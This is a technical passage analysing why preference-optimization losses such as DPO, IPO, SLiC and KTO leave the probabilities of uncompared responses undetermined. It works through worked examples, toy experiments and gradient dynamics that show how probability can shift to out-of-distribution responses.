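A language model computes its logits through many layers of weights instead of having a free logit for each response, and this can make the loss non-convex in a way that matters more.

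A simple case is a network whose logit difference between winner and loser is the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w_1 w_2})$. It is 0.018 at $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ but 0.693 at their midpoint, $(0, 0)$, so the loss is not convex in the weights. The gradient at $(0, 0)$ is zero, which on a convex loss would mean a minimum. Here, training that starts exactly at that point never moves, even though other weights give a much lower loss.

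Flat directions in the loss mean that many policies tie for the lowest loss, even when the policy is tabular. The starting point can affect which of these policies training reaches. If the loss is also non-convex in a network's weights, the starting point and the path of training affect both which policy the network reaches and whether it reaches the lowest loss. An optimizer that always found a global minimum would guarantee the lowest loss, but many policies would still tie for it.

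### Why IPO and SLiC keep the flat direction

For any smooth $g$, the Hessian in the logits is

$$H = \frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g''(m_i)\, q_i q_i^\top$$

where $q_i$ is the row of $Q$ for pair $i$. Changing $g$ changes the weight on each term but not the rows themselves. A change to the logits that leaves every margin alone is flat for all three losses.

The losses do differ in how firmly they fix the margins. Suppose there is one label, preferring response 1 to response 2, and no opposing label. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy for the two:

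| Method | Curvature $g''$ | Policies with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.25 at $m = 0$, 0.045 at $m = 3$, fading toward 0 | None; the loss keeps falling as $\pi_1/\pi_2$ grows |
| IPO | 2 everywhere | A line: $\pi_1 = 22{,}026\,\pi_2$ |
| SLiC | 0, except at the kink at $m = 1$ | An area: $\pi_1 \geq 22{,}026\,\pi_2$ |

IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, while SLiC only sets a minimum for it. Neither determines the probability of response 3.

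IPO's finite target therefore doesn't limit how far the whole distribution drifts from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives response 3 a probability of $10^{-10}$ and splits the rest evenly between the other responses. A policy that gives response 3 a probability of 0.99 can still have an IPO loss of zero, even though its KL divergence from the reference is about 23.

### When comparisons link every response

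For a given prompt, a change $u$ to the logits is flat only if it changes the logits of both responses in every compared pair by the same amount. So $u$ must be the same for all responses linked by a chain of comparisons. These responses form a group, and a response that the data never compares forms a group by itself. Each group can shift on its own, but shifting every group by the same amount doesn't change the policy. The number of free dimensions left in the policy is therefore the number of groups minus one.

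The running example has two groups, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, which leaves one free dimension. If all responses are in one group, the only flat direction is the constant shift, and normalization removes it.

A chain of comparisons linking all $K$ responses is enough to make the solution unique, so annotators need to compare only $K-1$ pairs. Suppose four annotators compare responses 1 and 3 in the running example and again split three to one in favor of response 1. The best policy is now unique, and it gives response 3 a probability of about 0.0000085. Before those four labels, any probability between 0 and 1 was equally good.

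For DPO to have a finite solution, the labels must satisfy Ford's condition as well as link the responses. For example, a single label preferring response 1 to response 3 would remove the flat direction but leave the loss without a minimum.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove uniqueness for IPO in an idealized setting. There is one prompt with a finite list of $K$ responses, and the policy has a free logit for each. Both responses in every pair come independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, which gives each response a positive probability. The analysis uses the true preference probabilities $P_{ij}$, as if the number of labels were unlimited, and these need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a KL weight of $\tau$, the only solution is

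$$\pi^*_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\; e^{w_i/\tau}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the average probability that response $i$ beats an opponent drawn from $\mu$. The proof uses the same linking argument, which applies because full support gives every pair some weight.

Chen and colleagues also present an analogous result for DPO, which defines the solution by a set of optimality conditions rather than an explicit formula. If we also assume that every $P_{ij}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, we can see why a unique solution exists. Full support links all the responses, so the loss is strictly convex except that adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Each response in a pair is also preferred some of the time, so the loss grows without limit as any two logits move apart, and the minimum must be at finite logits.

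Contrary to an inference in the IPO proof, the loss is not strictly convex in the probabilities themselves. For example, with two equally sampled responses, an even reference policy, a 90% preference for the first and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is concave around $\pi_1 = 0.85$. It still has a unique minimum, at $\pi_1 \approx 0.98$.

Full support is a property of the sampler, and it is much easier to achieve than coverage by a dataset. Any softmax policy has full support before anyone collects a label. The uniqueness result then relies on unlimited samples to turn that support into comparisons. If a Reddit post has 3.5 billion sensible summaries, linking them all would take about 3.5 billion comparisons, while the real dataset has about three for such a post.

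### A unique solution that favors the wrong response

A unique solution can still depend on which responses the sampler produces. To show this, Chen and colleagues construct preferences in which one response beats every other but IPO ranks a different response first. With three equally sampled responses, their construction gives these values:

- Response 1 beats response 2 and response 3, each 58% of the time.
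- Response 2 beats response 3 92% of the time.

Response 2 has a higher average win rate than response 1, 0.61 against 0.56, because it beats the weak response 3 so often. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, IPO's only solution gives the three responses probabilities of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.04. If the sampler instead draws response 1 with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, response 1 comes first, with an average win rate of 0.52 against 0.48 for response 2.

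It is debatable whether the first result is a failure, since doing well against a random opponent is a reasonable idea of quality. But people's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the sampling has changed. Chen and colleagues also study repeated training, where the trained policy becomes the next sampler, which raises separate questions.

These preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response that beats all others also has the highest average win rate. If preferences do fit that model and the policy is tabular, full coverage gives DPO a unique solution, which is exactly the optimal RLHF policy for the true rewards. As long as every pair has some weight, the sampling frequencies don't change that solution. Language models don't meet these conditions because their policies are not tabular.

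### A restricted policy with unlimited data

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption of a tabular policy and keeps everything else ideal. A policy with fewer parameters than there are responses can express only some implicit reward functions. If the true reward function isn't among them, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The paper shows that DPO picks the expressible function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true rewards, a perfect match is possible and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the policy has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and which pairs it fits better depends on the weights.

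Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\right), \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

The reference policy is $\theta = 0$, which gives each response a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering $\theta$ does the opposite. No value of $\theta$ makes both more likely relative to response 3.

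The true rewards ask for exactly that. The three comparisons ask for different values of the parameter:

| Pair | Policy's margin | True reward difference | Value of $\beta\theta$ that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | $2\beta\theta$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ |
| 1 against 3 | $\beta\theta$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| 2 against 3 | $-\beta\theta$ | $2$ | $-2$ |

DPO has to compromise. Minimizing the loss at $\beta = 1$ with unlimited labels gives these policies for different mixes of comparisons:

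| Share of comparisons: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | $\theta$ | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ (best) | $\pi_3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| One third each | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | −1.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.73 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

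In the second row, most labels correctly rank response 1 above response 3. This policy can raise response 1 above response 3 only by increasing $\theta$, which takes probability from response 2. Training therefore makes the best response (2) less likely, favors the second-best (1) and lowers the average reward below its starting value. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons.

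RLHF with accurate rewards can't end up with a lower average reward than the reference policy. The reference is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so RLHF would choose another policy only if its average reward were at least as high. A policy with a higher average reward isn't always closer to the RLHF solution, though. The policy in the fifth row has a higher average reward than the RLHF solution, but only because it is further from the reference than the penalty at $\beta = 1$ would justify.

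This failure isn't caused by flat directions, missing comparisons or a non-convex loss. The logits are linear in $\theta$, so the loss is strictly convex in $\theta$ and has exactly one minimum. The data include every pair of responses, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this kind of global coverage isn't enough for DPO to find the optimal policy.

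Gopalan and colleagues base their general analysis on a linear approximation that becomes accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. This example doesn't need the approximation, because the differences in log-probability are exactly linear in $\theta$. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of $\theta$ but not its sign, and any positive $\theta$ lowers the average reward.

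How much this matters for language models depends on whether parameters or data are in shorter supply. Gopalan and colleagues correctly stress that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. But if a large model can match nearly every label in a real dataset, as Fisch and colleagues' argument suggests, the most immediate problem is that different policies fit the data equally well. Misspecification would matter more with much more data, or if a developer trained only a small part of the network.

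### Auxiliary variables as a fix

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number $\delta$ and adds the winner's $\delta$ minus the loser's to the margin. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, and only the policy is used after training.

Without a restriction, the extra numbers could explain all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of $\delta$ that, as a change to the rewards, would leave the RLHF solution where it is. To a linear approximation, this means

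$$\sum_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}\, \delta_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref},i} = 0$$

In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition is $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. Setting $\delta = (1.5, 1.5, 0)$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$ matches all three reward differences in the table exactly. Because an exact match exists, training favors response 2 regardless of how often each pair appears.

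This also shows how local the guarantee is. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.050$ and exact RLHF gives about $-0.053$. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $-0.5$ and exact RLHF gives about $-1.0$, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested its generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model got 25.4% right, compared with 27.1% after training with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO was also better than DPO at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones for all three models they tested, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one setting.

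The results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO does significantly better than DPO when they train only the last layer or a small adapter, where misspecification should be worst. But when a model has more trainable parameters than the data has responses, the gradients for all those responses can be linearly independent. If they are, only $\delta = 0$ meets the condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, the implementation uses a soft penalty on each batch and keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Some of the improvement may come from those choices.

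AuxDPO does not help in the running example. For a tabular policy, the condition allows only a constant $\delta$, which cancels in every margin, so the probability of response 3 is no more constrained than before.

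## What do the toy experiments show?

Many policies can tie for the lowest preference loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one training will produce. A language model can write too many responses for anyone to track all their probabilities, so researchers have also trained models small enough for a computer to list every response. Rafailov and colleagues built one for their 2024 paper on overoptimization, to check that the shift toward unseen responses isn't just an artifact of training large language models.

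### A tree with 27 action sequences

The model makes choices in a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to the next. The process imitates how a language model writes, with each state standing for the tokens so far and each action adding one more. The start state offers three actions, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and each leads with certainty to its own new state. Those states each offer the same three actions, which lead to nine further states. There the model chooses a third time, but every action leads to the same end state.

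The policy therefore makes a choice in 13 states and can produce $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ action sequences, which represent 27 possible responses to one prompt. Because the third action doesn't affect the next state, the 27 sequences follow only nine different paths through the states.

The policy is a recurrent neural network, which reads the actions so far one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. In the first stage of training it imitates three demonstrations. In the second it learns from one preference pair, made up of two of those demonstrations:

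| Action sequence | In fine-tuning | In preference training | Probability after perfect fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1, a_0$ | Demonstration | Winner | 1/3 |
| $a_0, a_0, a_0$ | Demonstration | Loser | 1/3 |
| $a_2, a_2, a_2$ | Demonstration | Absent | 1/3 |
| The other 24 | Absent | Absent | 0 |

The paper's main text describes the first stage as training on preferred responses, but the appendix lists all three demonstrations as training data, including the losing one. Anyone rebuilding the experiment should follow the appendix. Rafailov and colleagues ran the second stage with DPO, IPO and SLiC, testing each at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

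The plots have one panel for the two compared sequences and another for OOD sequences. The third demonstration belongs with the OOD sequences because they are defined as absent from every preference pair, and a later replication explicitly classifies it that way. The reference policy gives this sequence a probability of about one third, so the OOD share is already about one third before preference training starts, and only a rise above that level is a shift.

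*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that OOD responses gain whatever net probability the two compared responses lose. This can happen even if the winner's probability doesn't fall. For example, if the winner, the loser and the OOD responses each start with one third, and the loser drops to zero while the winner stays at one third, the OOD share doubles to two thirds.

### What happened on the tree

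Rafailov and colleagues report that all three losses tended to move a significant share of the probability to OOD sequences. The two compared sequences could lose much of their probability, and what they lost gathered on a few OOD sequences instead of spreading over all of them. If one of those few is the third demonstration, part of the probability went to a response that the developers had trained the model to imitate. That would be a much milder failure than a shift to a sequence absent from both stages of training.

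In one plotted DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$, the winner seemed to keep a substantial share of the probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn against relying on that run because the DPO curves were noisy, and they plot three more runs at the same setting. They saw similar noise with IPO and SLiC. In a main-text caption, they state more firmly that the probability of the compared sequences decreases during training.

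The paper interprets the variation between DPO runs as a sign that the loss has many solutions, which differ in how much probability they give to out-of-distribution sequences. The runs are consistent with that, but they would probably vary even if one policy were best. Each run may start from different random weights, which lead to a somewhat different reference policy. The loss is also non-convex in a network's weights, which alone can lead two runs to different policies.

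The choice of $\beta$ made little difference to the overall pattern, although the three values set very different targets. If the reference policy makes the two compared sequences equally likely, IPO's target and SLiC's minimum are both a ratio of $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1. A policy can meet each of these targets and leave the third demonstration exactly where it was:

| $\beta$ | Target ratio, winner to loser | Winner | Loser | Third demonstration |
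|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.587 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.667 | 0.00003 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | about $3 \times 10^{43}$ | 0.667 | about $10^{-44}$ | 0.333 |

The preferred response gains probability in every row, so no setting of IPO or SLiC requires it to lose any. DPO's loss has no finite target, but it can also get arbitrarily close to zero while the share of probability on out-of-distribution (OOD) sequences stays at one third. Fitting the preference label therefore did not require moving probability to OOD sequences.

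In a separate appendix, Rafailov and colleagues predict that a smaller $\beta$ should make the problem worse. They treat each logit as an estimate of the value of choosing that token. The value of a partial response then depends on the estimates for all its possible continuations, including ones absent from the data. A small $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest estimate. If the reference policy makes three continuations equally likely and their estimated values are 1, 0 and 0, the combined value is 0.99 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.57 at $\beta = 0.5$. A single overestimate therefore raises the combined value more when $\beta$ is small. The tree experiment could have tested this prediction, but they describe the trends as consistent across the three values of $\beta$ and don't mention a stronger shift at 0.01.

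The tree has no reward function, so nothing makes $(a_2, a_2, a_2)$ or any other unseen sequence better or worse than the winner. The experiment can therefore show that probability moves to unseen sequences, but not that quality falls.

Rafailov and colleagues also say that they used one preference pair on purpose, to exaggerate the shortage of data. In one respect the shortage is less extreme than in real data, because the pair covers 2 of 27 sequences, while annotators see about five of the billions of sensible summaries of a Reddit post. But a real dataset has tens of thousands of other pairs that train the same network. These may counteract a bad side effect of one pair or add to it, and we can't tell which from the tree.

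### A replication with 100 random seeds

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the same demonstrations and the same pair with 100 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights. Their network has a hidden size of 3, meaning that its running summary is three numbers. They trained it for 50 passes over the demonstrations and then 200 over the pair.

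A plain recurrent network of this size has about 36 weights, more than the 26 numbers needed to describe any policy on the tree (two for each of the 13 choices). But it uses the same output weights for all 13 choices, so changing one choice will usually change others.

Gorbatovski and colleagues count nine possible paths through the states, of which two are in the pair and seven are OOD. Counting action sequences instead would give 25 OOD sequences. A plot would then need more curves, but the OOD share of probability would stay the same as long as each path's probability includes all three final actions and the pair means two paths. If only the exact winning sequence counts as the winner, moving probability from $(a_1, a_1, a_0)$ to $(a_1, a_1, a_2)$ is a shift to an OOD sequence, whereas if the whole path counts, the winner's probability is unchanged.

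On average across seeds, DPO and IPO both raised the probability of out-of-distribution sequences. This is better evidence than a few noisy runs, although an average can't show whether the probability rose a little in most networks or a lot in a few.

They also tested their own method, which updates the reference policy during training. One version replaces the reference with the current policy every eight steps. The other blends the two after every step, giving the current policy a weight of 0.6. With either version, DPO and IPO made the winner more likely and the OOD sequences less likely.

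Changing the reference policy moves the zero point of the margin but leaves the loss flat in all the same directions. Yet with the new reference, training moved probability toward the winner instead of the OOD sequences. Where the probability goes on the tree therefore depends on the path that training takes, and knowing which policies have equal loss isn't enough to predict it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that if training happens to start by lowering both compared probabilities, this may be hard to reverse because the curvature of the DPO loss fades as the margin grows. In their account, updating the reference restores the curvature. The toy results fit this account but don't test it against others. Updating the reference also keeps the margin small, so training keeps pushing the two sequences apart at close to full strength, and that alone might change the outcome.

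A third loss in the replication, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), showed no shift even with a fixed reference policy. Its winner became more likely. KTO scores each response separately:

$$\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(z - \hat{r}(y_w)\big) + \lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - z\big)$$

Here $z$ is the policy's average implicit reward over its own responses, and the two $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. If the winner and loser both become less likely by the same factor, the margin doesn't change but the KTO loss generally does.

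In the three-response example, the only label prefers response 1 to response 2. The policies $(0.80, 0.000014, 0.20)$ and $(0.01, 0.00000017, 0.99)$ have the same DPO loss. With both weights set to 1, their KTO losses are 0.75 and 0.79, so KTO favors the policy that keeps most of its probability on response 1. The gap is small, and one toy problem is little evidence that KTO avoids the shift in general, but the result is what we'd expect if the problem arises partly because DPO's loss depends only on the margin.

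### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues designed a different test to accompany their theorem comparing DPO with reinforcement learning. It has eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. Response $i$ is the best answer to prompt $i$, so the best answers lie on the diagonal of an 8-by-8 grid of prompts and responses. The policy is a small feed-forward network that takes the prompt's number and outputs a probability for each response.

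The toy experiments use randomly generated preference pairs that follow the rule about best answers, and they include only some of the possible pairs for each prompt. Some responses appear in no pair for their prompt, so the DPO loss leaves their probabilities undetermined.

After DPO training, several responses outside the preference data were more likely than under the reference policy. In the case that Xu and colleagues single out, the probability of one such response rose from 0.11 to 0.23. An even split among the eight responses would give each 0.125. The other seven shared the remaining 0.77, so the best answer could still be the most likely one.

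The researchers also trained a reward model on the same preference pairs and used it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside those pairs. PPO still kept the probability of the responses marked in the paper's figure low, and it learned the optimal policy.

Xu and colleagues credit PPO's KL penalty, which applies to any response the policy produces, but this can only be part of the explanation. The exact RLHF optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an uncovered response with the same learned reward as the best answer would get the same boost. For PPO to find the best answers, the reward model must have scored the uncovered responses at least a little lower, or PPO must have stopped before it reached the optimum. A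 small difference in reward would be enough, since at $\beta = 0.1$ a gap of 0.3 raises the best answer's probability relative to an uncovered response's by a factor of about 20.

Unlike the tree, this test has a known best response for each prompt. PPO learned the optimal policy while giving the marked responses low probability, so those responses aren't the best answers. Moving probability from a best answer to one of them makes the policy worse. But the increase from 0.11 to 0.23 in one cell of the grid doesn't show where DPO took the probability from. If it came from other poor answers, the policy may be no worse overall. Comparing the average quality of the responses before and after training would show whether the policy got worse.

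### Two small studies from 2025

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a single question, "11 × 12 = ?", whose correct answer is 132. It tracks the average log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the dispreferred answers and another output, $y^*$, that isn't preferred. DPO made both the preferred answers and $y^*$ more likely. The paper attributes the rise of $y^*$ to its high probability after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the paper's theorem about a single DPO update.

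Here the preferred answer also gained probability, so the problem can occur without the preferred answer's probability falling. A developer who monitored only the preferred answers during training would have seen an improvement. Because the question has a right answer, we can say that probability on a different number is a mistake. But we can't tell from a single arithmetic question how often this happens.

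*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) simulates how strongly DPO and PPO-like methods update different responses, without training a policy. It assumes that the model's output follows a bell curve. A PPO-like update is multiplied by the response's own probability, but a DPO update isn't. If two otherwise identical responses have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the PPO-like method updates the more probable one 100 times as strongly as the other, while DPO updates both equally.

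When the simulated data are drawn evenly from all responses, DPO makes much larger updates to responses that the model rarely produces. When the data come from the model's own distribution, the two methods behave similarly. The paper calls the rare responses out-of-distribution (OOD), but they appear in the simulated pairs, so the result doesn't show what happens to responses absent from the data. It does suggest that DPO has more influence over the unlikely parts of the model's distribution when the pairs differ from the model's own output.

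### The same labels without shared weights

The tree and 8-by-8 grid experiments both use networks whose weights affect many responses. We can see how much this matters by working out what gradient descent would do to a policy with a separate logit for each response.

On the tree, the policy has a free logit for each action in each of the 13 states and starts with a probability of one third for each demonstration. The winner begins with $a_1$ and the loser with $a_0$. Training on this label raises the first logit for $a_1$, lowers the one for $a_0$ by the same amount and leaves the one for $a_2$ unchanged. Once both logits have moved by 2, the first action is $a_1$ with probability 0.867, $a_0$ with probability 0.016 and $a_2$ with probability 0.117. The third demonstration's probability has dropped from 0.333 to 0.117, while the winner's has risen.

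Here the OOD share falls, although the loss is as flat as before. Adding 5 to the first logit for $a_2$ would raise the third demonstration to 0.95 without changing the loss, but gradient descent doesn't make this change because the loss has no gradient in that direction. The rise that Rafailov and colleagues observed must therefore come from something this simplified policy lacks, such as shared weights, an uneven reference policy or a different optimizer.

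The same reasoning applies to the grid. Suppose the reference policy gives all eight responses a probability of 0.125, and one label raises the winner's logit by 2 and lowers the loser's by 2. The softmax denominator grows from 8 to 13.5, and each uncovered response falls from 0.125 to 0.074. More labels can't raise an uncovered response above 0.125, because every update adds as much to one logit as it subtracts from another, and when the logits start equal, this keeps the denominator from falling below 8. With separate logits and plain gradient descent, an uncovered response could rise from 0.11 to 0.23 only if the reference policy were quite uneven for that prompt.

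The loss is flat in some directions, which explains why it doesn't prevent the probability of responses outside the data from rising, but this flatness doesn't cause the rise. Comparing a policy that has a separate logit for each response with a neural network would show how much of the rise comes from shared weights, provided both were trained on the same labels, from the same reference policy and with the same optimizer.

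## Does gradient training reach the bad solutions?

The DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of unseen responses, so many policies can have the lowest loss. Training starts from the reference policy and lowers the loss in small steps, and where it ends up depends on how the policy's parameters determine its probabilities. Training on one preference pair usually does little harm if every response has its own logit, but it can move nearly all the probability to a response that nobody compared if responses share parameters.

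### One logit per response

For a tabular policy and a single pair, the margin $m$ is $\beta(z_w - z_l)$ plus a constant, where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the logits of the winner and the loser. Write $z_u$ for the logit of any unseen response. The gradient of the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u} = 0$$

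Each step of gradient descent raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves every other logit where it was. Let $s$ be the total change in each of the two logits since training began, and let $\pi_w$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_u$ be the starting probabilities of the winner, the loser and all unseen responses together. Then

$$\pi_w(s) = \frac{\pi_w e^{s}}{D}, \qquad \pi_l(s) = \frac{\pi_l e^{-s}}{D}, \qquad \pi_u(s) = \frac{\pi_u}{D}, \qquad D = \pi_w e^{s} + \pi_l e^{-s} + \pi_u$$

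Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^s$ gives $\pi_w / (\pi_w + \pi_l e^{-2s} + \pi_u e^{-s})$. The denominator shrinks as $s$ grows, so the winner's probability always rises, and it approaches 1. For the unseen responses,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log \pi_u(s) = \pi_l(s) - \pi_w(s)$$

They gain probability only while the loser is likelier than the winner.

In the running example, the reference policy is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and three of four labels prefer response 1 to response 2. The gradients on the two logits are again equal and opposite, and training stops when response 1 is 59,049 times as likely as response 2. The two logits move equally far in opposite directions, so the weight of response 1 is multiplied by 243 and that of response 2 is divided by 243. The three weights are then 97.2, 0.0016 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.998, 0.000017 and 0.002.

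Response 3 therefore ends with a probability of about 0.2%, although the loss would be equally low if it were 99%. Gradient descent adds a constraint that the loss doesn't impose. Since $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_3$ never change, the quantity $\pi_1\pi_2/\pi_3^2$ keeps its starting value of 4. For the policy that gives response 3 a probability of 99%, this quantity is about two billionths, so training from this reference policy can't reach that policy.

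With any number of pairs, the gradient is still a combination of the rows of the matrix $Q$, so plain gradient descent never moves the logits along a flat direction. If the loss has a minimum, training ends at the policy whose logits are closest to the reference's among those that minimize the loss. This would no longer hold with weight decay, which is often added to pull all parameters toward zero, because it also changes the logits of unseen responses.

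### When the loser starts out likelier

Unseen responses can still gain in a tabular policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.01, the loser 0.90 and everything else 0.09:

| Change in each logit, $s$ | Winner | Loser | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.426 | 0.315 |
| 2.25 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.322 |
| 4.5 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
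| 6 | 0.978 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

At first the loser's probability falls faster than the winner's rises, because the winner's probability is so small that even a large relative increase adds little. The difference goes to the unseen responses in proportion to their existing probabilities. Their total share peaks when the winner and the loser are equally likely. It returns to its starting value when the two have exchanged probabilities, then keeps falling.

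The damage therefore depends on when training stops. With a single label, IPO stops at a margin of 1, or $s = 1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives $s = 5$, which is well past the peak, and the unseen share is 0.057. At $\beta \approx 0.22$, IPO stops almost exactly at the peak. DPO would eventually pass the peak at any $\beta$, but at $\beta = 1$ its gradient at the peak is about 2% as strong as at the start, so a real run could easily end near the peak.

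It is probably common for the losing response to start out more likely than the winning one. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so a long winning response will often be less likely than a short losing one.

When a prompt has several preference pairs, a winner's probability can fall even in a tabular policy. Suppose training has almost finished separating one pair, while a high-probability winner from another pair is still rising quickly. The softmax denominator then grows faster than the first winner's weight, but the probability the first winner loses goes to another response that annotators preferred.

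If the reference policy gives each token of a 32-token summary a probability of 0.3, the whole summary has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. Unseen responses therefore hold nearly all the probability when training starts and for a long time afterward. Training a tabular policy doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another, because their logits stay fixed. If a bad unseen response was a thousand times less likely than a good unseen one before training, it still is afterward. A language model can start favoring a bad response over other unseen ones only if updates on the compared responses also affect the unseen ones.

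### Responses that share tokens

In Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model, shared parameters can lead gradient training to the bad solutions. The policy has one score for each token in the vocabulary and draws every token of a response independently from the same softmax over those scores, so the probability of a response depends only on how often it uses each token.

Fisch and colleagues train this policy on a single pair of responses, both of length $n$, starting with all scores at zero. Let $\Delta_j$ be the number of times token $j$ occurs in the winner minus the number of times it occurs in the loser. The gradient of the margin is proportional to $\Delta$, so the scores are always $\tau\Delta$, where the number $\tau$ grows throughout training. Scores rise for tokens that occur more often in the winner, fall for tokens that occur more often in the loser, and stay at zero for tokens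 that occur equally often in both.

Now take the token with the largest $\Delta$ and let $\hat{y}$ be the response that repeats it $n$ times. The softmax denominators cancel in the comparison between the winner and $\hat{y}$:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(\hat{y})} = -\tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{y_{w,i}}\big)$$

where $y_{w,i}$ is the winner's $i$-th token. No term in the sum is negative, so the winner can only lose ground to the repetitive response as $\tau$ grows. This is their Proposition 3. They print it for the difference between the probabilities themselves, but the proof is about log-probabilities, as here.

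Their Proposition 2 gives an upper limit on the winner's probability, and this limit never rises during training. The limit is the same ratio, $\pi(y_w)/\pi(\hat{y})$, which is at least $\pi(y_w)$ because $\pi(\hat{y})$ is at most 1. The ratio starts at 1, far above the winner's actual probability. So the proposition doesn't show that the winner's probability falls from the first step, and that probability often rises for a while.

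They also state that the limit falls strictly whenever $\Delta$ has more than one nonzero entry, but this condition isn't quite sufficient. The limit falls only if the winner also contains some token other than those with the largest $\Delta$. Any two responses of equal length with different token counts meet the stated condition, because the entries of $\Delta$ sum to zero. This includes the pair with winner "bb" and loser "cc", but there the winner is itself the repetitive response, so the ratio stays at 1 and the winner's probability climbs toward 1.

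### A two-token example

Let the vocabulary be a, b and c, the winner "ab" and the loser "ac". All nine two-token responses start with a probability of 0.111. Both responses contain one a, so a's score never moves, while b's score rises and c's falls by the same amount:

| Scores of b and c | "ab" (winner) | "ac" (loser) | "bb" (unseen) | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
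| +0.83, −0.83 | 0.165 | 0.031 | 0.378 | 0.614 |
| +2, −2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 | 0.513 |
| +4, −4 | 0.018 | 0.000006 | 0.964 | 0.371 |

The winner's probability rises to 0.165 and then falls below its starting value, while "bb" ends up with almost all of the probability. The loss is still 0.371 in the last row, so this happens long before DPO has fitted the label closely.

A low loss doesn't require any of this. The policy could make a and b equally likely and c almost impossible, which would give "ab" a probability near 0.25, the highest this model allows, and bring the loss as close to zero as we like. To keep a and b equally likely, training would have to raise a's score along with b's. But a occurs once in each response, so its score cancels in the margin and receives no gradient, and here gradient descent ends up in a bad solution.

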